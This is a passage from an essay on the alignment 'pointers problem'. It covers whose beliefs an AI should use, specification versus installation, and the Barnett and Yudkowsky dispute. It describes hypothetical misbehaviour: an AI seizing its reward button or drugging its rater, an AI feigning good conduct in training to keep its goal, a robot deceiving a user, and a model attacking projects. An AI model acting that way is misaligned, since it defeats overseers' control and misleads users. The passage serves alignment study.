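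Richard Ngo's answer is similar but simpler. The AI should work out what concepts people have, adjust those concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and then use them. He thinks only an extreme sceptic would suppose that almost nothing people care about could fit into a more accurate view of the world. You can want more tables even if tables aren't part of fundamental physics. Demski agreed, but said that few AI designs work this way. When he suggested something similar in 2018, many people insisted that the AI should use its own, better concepts.

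These answers fit together fairly well. Translation can handle the clear cases, and an error can tell the AI when to ask people what they would endorse. The weak point is that people would probably decide based on the AI's own explanations. The family could come to endorse "no symptoms" as the meaning of "cured" because the AI made it sound sensible, whether or not it is.

### Whose beliefs should the system use?

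Even if the daughter and the robot mean the same thing by contentment, they may disagree about how to bring it about. Suppose her father is ill and there is no time for tests. The daughter and the robot both think the usual treatment has a 60 percent chance of working. The robot thinks a new treatment has a 90 percent chance, but the daughter thinks it has a 20 percent chance.

A robot that combines her values with its own beliefs will use the new treatment. Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues that this robot is not fully aligned with her, even if it has learned her utility function perfectly. He proposes that it choose the action a that maximises

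E_H[ u | the robot does a when it has evidence e ]

where E_H is the average according to her beliefs instead of the robot's. This robot would use the old treatment.

A commenter objected that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner thought this was a waste of money. Demski replied that this depends on whether the owner has reason to trust the AI about lotteries. The formula uses the owner's beliefs to evaluate a policy, such as using a new treatment whenever the robot is 90 percent sure it will work. If she believes that such robots are right 85 percent of the time when they are that sure, she will prefer the policy to a treatment that works 60 percent of the time. The robot can then use what it knows, to the extent that she trusts it. This also answers much of the worry that human beliefs are too poor to rely on, because people have beliefs about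 which experts and methods are reliable.

Another reason Demski gives for not separating the daughter's values from her beliefs is that her choices don't fully distinguish the two. If she ignores a possibility, she may think it very unlikely, or she may not care what happens if it is true. A 1 percent chance with stakes of 100 affects a decision as much as a 50 percent chance with stakes of 2. The same ambiguity applies to the diamond maximiser, which would behave identically whether it gave nuclear physics zero probability or had no preferences about what happens if nuclear physics is true. A robot that replaced the daughter's beliefs with its own but kept the utilities attributed to her could therefore end up with preferences she never had.

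Kosoy agrees that the AI should adopt the user's initial beliefs as well as the user's goal. Kosoy argues that the AI could still do better than the user because it can take different actions and observe different things. This includes using a computer to run calculations the user can't, then using the results in ways that the user's own beliefs would justify.

Both proposals require the AI to know what a person believes, but people's beliefs are often inconsistent, so the AI would have to decide which beliefs are mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with wants. Demski also concedes that the daughter may not be able to understand the policy she is supposed to judge, because the evidence e could be a huge stream of data that means nothing to her.

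## Is the pointers problem one of specification or of installation

Researchers disagree about whether the pointers problem is one of specification (stating the right goal) or of installation (getting the system to pursue it). Language models that understand what people want have probably made the problem much easier if it is one of specification, but may have helped very little if it is one of installation.

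### Wentworth, Ngo and the four aliens

Alignment researchers often divide the work into outer alignment, choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, getting the trained system to pursue that objective. These roughly match specification and installation. In the discussion under his essay, Wentworth said that outer alignment, as he thinks of it, is mostly the problem of pointing to values.

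He described the whole alignment problem as getting an AI to do what he means. The pointers problem is the part about specifying what he means well enough that someone could use the specification to get an AI to do it, assuming they can get an AI to follow a specification at all. He treated inner alignment and keeping an AI open to correction as separate problems.

Ngo instead thought that alignment consists of pointing plus motivation. Suppose you talk to an alien about happiness until you both agree on exactly what the word refers to, but the alien doesn't care whether humans are happy. Ngo considered the remaining problem one of motivation. Concepts without referents, such as ghosts, cause trouble only for pointing.

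Wentworth answered that people also need a way to single out the matching variable inside the AI. Ngo objected that a pointer would then have to be a different thing for every kind of mind, which was the purpose of his four aliens:

| What changes the alien's behaviour | What would have to serve as the pointer | What Wentworth says people must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | A precise English phrase | The phrase covers everything people care about that the alien wouldn't guess |
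| Rewards | A few labelled examples | The examples reward the intended thing in every relevant respect |
| Brain surgery | A cluster of neurons and its connections | The neurons reliably correspond to the intended concept |
| Millennia of selective breeding | A millennium of supervision | The same as for rewards, with less help from the alien's built-in assumptions |

Ngo concluded that anything strong enough to change behaviour in all these cases is more like a whole alignment scheme than a pointer. Wentworth replied that all four entries in the last column describe essentially the same task, which is to single out the intended thing and nothing else.

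Wentworth seems right that there is a common task, which is easiest to see in the surgical case. A surgeon could know exactly which neurons represent human happiness and still not know how to connect them to the alien's wants. These two problems are much harder to separate for the alien that learns from rewards. The rewards are evidence of what people want, but they also change what the alien wants. If it ends up wanting the wrong thing, we could say either that the examples were ambiguous or that the alien learned the wrong lesson from them. AI systems trained on rewards and examples are most like this alien.

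Ngo then asked whether solving outer alignment and reward tampering together would solve the pointers problem in machine learning. Wentworth said he wouldn't even include reward tampering. Ngo didn't pursue the point because he thought they were returning to an older disagreement about whether it makes sense to discuss outer alignment in isolation.

### Turner's objection to loss functions

Turner questioned whether the examples have to reward exactly the intended thing, and asked Wentworth whether the human reward system does this when it gives people their values. A child can grow up to love her grandfather even though nothing in her brain ever measured his welfare. Wentworth replied that he had been assuming the usual plan, in which the trained system's objective is supposed to match the training objective. Designers who drop that plan still have to know what values they want the finished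 system to have. He thinks people don't yet understand even what kind of thing a value is, including what it takes as inputs.

Turner had a similar exchange with Demski, who had described the problem of compressed pointers as one of specifying a loss function for learning human values. A loss function measures the error that training is meant to reduce. Turner disagreed. He saw the question as how to train an AI so that its thinking reliably develops into caring about people, in whatever form that takes in its own ontology, even if it has no concept of people.

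In Demski's version, designers can in principle check before training whether the loss function describes the right thing. Turner's version makes nearly the whole problem one of installation, because a loss function can be good without describing anything people want, as long as training produces a system that cares about them.

Demski first replied that it might be wise to get a system to understand early on that its task is to learn human values, because later mistakes would then be easier to correct. Demski was pessimistic about instilling particular values directly, partly from imagining a group of people arguing over which ones to teach. Turner wasn't sure that the indirect goal would be easier to instil. To Turner, wanting to do right by humans while being unsure what "humans" refers to is an exotic value, whereas many people already want others to have plenty of resources and the freedom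 to use them.

Demski also argued that when learning works, it is because the feedback is evidence about the thing to be learned and the learner starts with assumptions that let it interpret this evidence well. Writing those assumptions down can help people understand what training will do, even if the network contains no formula for them. Turner accepted this and said their disagreement on this point had mostly been about language.

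Demski raised a form of the human simulator problem, in which part of the system models the feedback process and feedback on outputs can't discourage it. This is as much a problem for Turner's version as for Demski's. A designer who gives up on describing the father's contentment in a loss function still needs a way to make the robot care about his contentment rather than about what the raters will say. If the training signal doesn't favour one over the other, the result depends on the network's learning tendencies, so the designer needs to know what those are.

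### Whether a good model of human values is enough

In 2023 people began to argue about the same division using evidence from a real system. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, said that researchers at MIRI had described two difficulties: writing down a function that judges outcomes as people would, and getting an AI to care about it. He thought GPT-4 showed that the first was easier than they had suggested.

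He cited a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that they had expected it to be hard. In the talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares first faulted Mickey's instructions for leaving out other things Mickey cared about, which is a specification failure.

Barnett claimed that people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer, and that its successors would soon do this about as reliably as an ordinary person. He distinguished this from mere understanding, because an AI that understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. He didn't say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them. If people can consult a function that judges outcomes this way, he argued, they no longer need to put everything they value into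 the AI's goal. The AI only has to care about what the function returns, and a short piece of code can refer to the function.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict human judgements. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because people have to get those values into the AI's preferences, which is a different and harder task than getting them into its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need good bearings, but a lack of them isn't what prevents anyone from building it.

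He also denied that anyone can simply connect a function to an AI. The function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person who presses a button. An AI that investigates what controls the button may decide to drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought supervisors could probably stay in control, since checking work tends to be easier than doing it and tools without goals of their own could help them check.

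#### A recipe that nobody can follow

One commenter on the dispute explained MIRI's side with a story about growing meat from cow cells. Alice needs cells with about 500 changes to their genes. Bob tells her the target is no longer complicated, because a new paper gives a formula for scoring genomes and she can just refer to it. Alice answers that she now knows what to put in the genome but still can't put it there. Another commenter objected that the story fits a time when nobody had any idea how to direct an AI using what it knows, and that there are now several plausible plans for doing so. The objection is fair, but such a plan would have to work before a specification of the AI's goal could help much.

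A related argument is that the complexity of human values matters less here than people think. Suppose designers had no influence over an AI's goal, and it were picked at random from all goals that take 50 bits to describe. The chance of getting the one they wanted would be about one in 10¹⁵, even though that goal would be far simpler than human values. The difficulty in this imaginary case therefore comes from the lack of influence. The argument doesn't show that real developers have so little influence, and they obviously have some.

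#### What the function takes as input

I think the dispute passes over a difficulty that is closer to the pointers problem as Wentworth stated it.

Barnett's function takes a state of the world as input, but a language model receives only a description of one. If the care robot sends the model a photograph of a smiling man, the model may approve for the same reason the daughter does. A model that judges as well as an ordinary person also has that person's blind spots, such as overrating some drugs and failing to detect some tampering. So GPT-4 and its successors help with pointing when somebody can describe the outcome accurately and in familiar terms, but they help much less when it is hard to find out what happened.

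#### Why beliefs are easier to correct than preferences

A defender of MIRI's position argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. If the care robot misunderstands heart failure, its predictions about patients will be wrong and training will correct them. If its goal is for people to smile rather than to be content, its predictions may be just as accurate. A critic replied that developers can use training to penalise anything they choose. They could devote half of the examples to good conduct, and the corrections would become finer as the robot improved.

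The defender answered with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes it will calculate more of them by pleasing its programmers. It behaves well in training, so training never corrects its goal. Training does shape conduct, and the critic is right that nothing makes preferences immune to it. But training can correct a preference only through behaviour that shows the preference to be wrong.

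Better understanding also makes wrong goals easier to pick out. Suppose that, given a network's world model, it takes 40 bits to pick out "what people value" and 30 bits to pick out "what raters approve of". If each extra bit halves the chance that training finds a goal, the second is about 1,000 times as likely as the first. Now suppose a better world model reduces these figures to 30 and 20 bits. Both goals are easier to pick out, but training is still about 1,000 times as likely to find the second. The numbers are invented, and real training may not favour short descriptions so neatly, but the example shows why a better model of human values doesn't necessarily make an AI more likely to adopt them.

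### Four questions for diagnosing a failure

When a system does the wrong thing, its designers can ask four questions in order and stop at the first "no":

1. Does the concept have a referent?
2. Does the system's world model represent it?
3. Does the pointer pick it out, and nothing else?
4. Does the system's behaviour depend on it?

If the answer to the first question is no, the specification has failed, however well the system learns. In a 2025 essay, Wentworth gives the example of a farmer who wants a new hen to be third in the pecking order. If the first hen pecks the second, the second pecks the third, and the third pecks the first, there is no order for the new hen to be third in. The farmer can try to create an order, or go back to whatever he wanted one for. The second option resembles what Arbital advises for people who had come to value caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought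 to be.

If the learned model has no single variable for the concept, whether to call the problem one of specification or of installation depends on the remedy. Designers may be able to express the concept as a combination of other variables in the model, in which case they need a better specification. But if a robot predicts a man's week entirely from his routine and has no information about how he feels, rewording a goal about his feelings won't help. The robot has to learn more about the world first, and neither label describes that very well.

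If the answer to the third question is "no", the specification has failed, because a system that pursued exactly what the pointer picks out would still do the wrong thing. If only the fourth answer is "no", the installation has failed, as with Ngo's alien who understands happiness but doesn't care about it.

Applied to four cases from earlier sections, the questions give these answers:

| Case | Referent? | In the model? | Does the pointer pick it out? | Does behaviour depend on it? | Kind of failure |
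|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wants ghosts to be happy | No | | | | Specification |
| A reporter simulates the people who labelled its training data, mistakes included | Yes | Yes, by assumption | No | No | Specification |
| Mythos 5 attacks a project it can recognise as real | Yes | Yes, judging by its answers | Yes | Very little | Installation |
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Yes | Unclear | The reward does, but the training levels don't | No | Disputed |

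The Mythos 5 row is less certain than it looks. If motivated reasoning explains the attacks, the model may have acted on a concept of harm after all, but held a false belief about whom it could harm.

#### When the training signal does both jobs

The agent's failure in CoinRun can be classed as one of either specification or installation. The reward program was correct in every possible level, so a system that pursued exactly what it rewarded would have fetched the coin. By that standard, the failure was one of installation. But Wentworth required the examples for the second alien to leave no room for a wrong interpretation, and the CoinRun training levels left plenty. By his standard, the pointer failed, which makes the failure one of specification. Moving the coin around during training fixes the problem under either label.

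CoinRun's reward program gives an answer even for levels the agent never played, but human ratings cover only the cases that were rated. Suppose raters label 10,000 of the care robot's reports, all correctly, and the robot later deceives the daughter about something no rater could have checked. Whether the ratings specified honesty depends on what they stand for. If they stand for what the raters would have said about the new case, the robot may be following them perfectly, and the specification was wrong. If they stand for what the raters meant, the specification was right and the installation failed. The 10,000 labels are the same in both descriptions, so examining them more closely can't settle which is correct.

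The distinction between specification and installation is more useful when the pointer exists separately from the training. Designers can check what a written instruction means, or what a variable found inside a network represents, before they train a system to follow it. They can then test whether the system's behaviour depends on it. With reward alone, they usually have to test both at once.

### Is this the main obstacle to aimability?

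Wentworth's recent writing keeps specification and installation apart but treats specification as the step where most plans get stuck. In the 2025 essay, he says that a language model by itself is neither aligned nor misaligned. Once somebody connects it to the world and gives it an objective, one can ask how well the stated objective matches human values and how well the system's effects match the stated objective. He adds that a sentence in English is not yet a goal. A request to light a candle leaves open whether the rest of the house may burn, whereas an actual goal has to settle this. He still considers it a central open question what form a goal takes and what its inputs are.

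At the end of that year, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he and his colleague David Lorell still aimed to understand abstraction well enough to find a good target among an AI's internal concepts, and then to retarget its search. They focus on natural abstraction because they see it as the most robust bottleneck across a wide range of plans. Natural latents, their main result so far, describe what information a concept has to carry more than how a mind represents it. They write that how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment is still a wide-open question.

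The best argument for calling specification the main obstacle is that installation depends on it. Retargeting a search, for example, is useful only to designers who know what target to give it. Checking the result requires the same knowledge. Someone who can't tell a variable for contentment from one for smiles can't tell whether a robot has learned to pursue contentment, and may count a failed installation as a success. On this argument, methods of installation can't improve very far until people can say what they are trying to install.

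A commenter on the 2025 plan goes further and doubts that the world model will contain the target at all. Concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, and what people would come to value after long reflection depends on it even more. The commenter finds it hard to imagine how anyone would point a search at those values, even in a system whose search can take any target. If the commenter is right, success with gases and trees won't carry over to the concepts that matter most.

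The best argument against specification being the main obstacle is that aimability covers any intended goal, and even goals that are easy to specify are hard to install. Collecting a coin in a video game is easy to specify, but training produced an agent that ran to the end of the level instead. Calculating digits of pi is even easier to specify, yet nobody has a dependable way to make a very capable system care only about that. Yudkowsky argues more generally that alignment would be too hard even with a perfect evaluator of outcomes, because nobody knows how to get an AI to point at anything.

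Much of the disagreement is about the word "point". Yudkowsky uses it to mean giving a system a goal, whereas Wentworth uses it to mean saying what the goal is. If the pointers problem includes both, it could well be the main obstacle to aimability, but then it is nearly the whole alignment problem, which was Ngo's complaint about the aliens. If it covers only specification, calling it the main obstacle looks too strong for current systems. They have learned from human writing and can apply most everyday concepts correctly, and some of their worst failures occur when they don't act on concepts they can apply.

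Even for these systems, though, specification affects behaviour more than that contrast suggests. A plain prohibition made Mythos 5 attack far less often, although it changed only the words, not the network. The case for Wentworth's ranking is also stronger for future systems that learn mostly from their own experiments, because their concepts may be further from ours.

Researchers could investigate this by training the same robot towards two goals, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees and keeping its occupant content, and then putting it in unfamiliar homes. If it reliably pursued the temperature goal but not the contentment goal, that would suggest the difficulty lies mainly in the concept. If it lost track of both about equally often, better concepts would probably not be enough.
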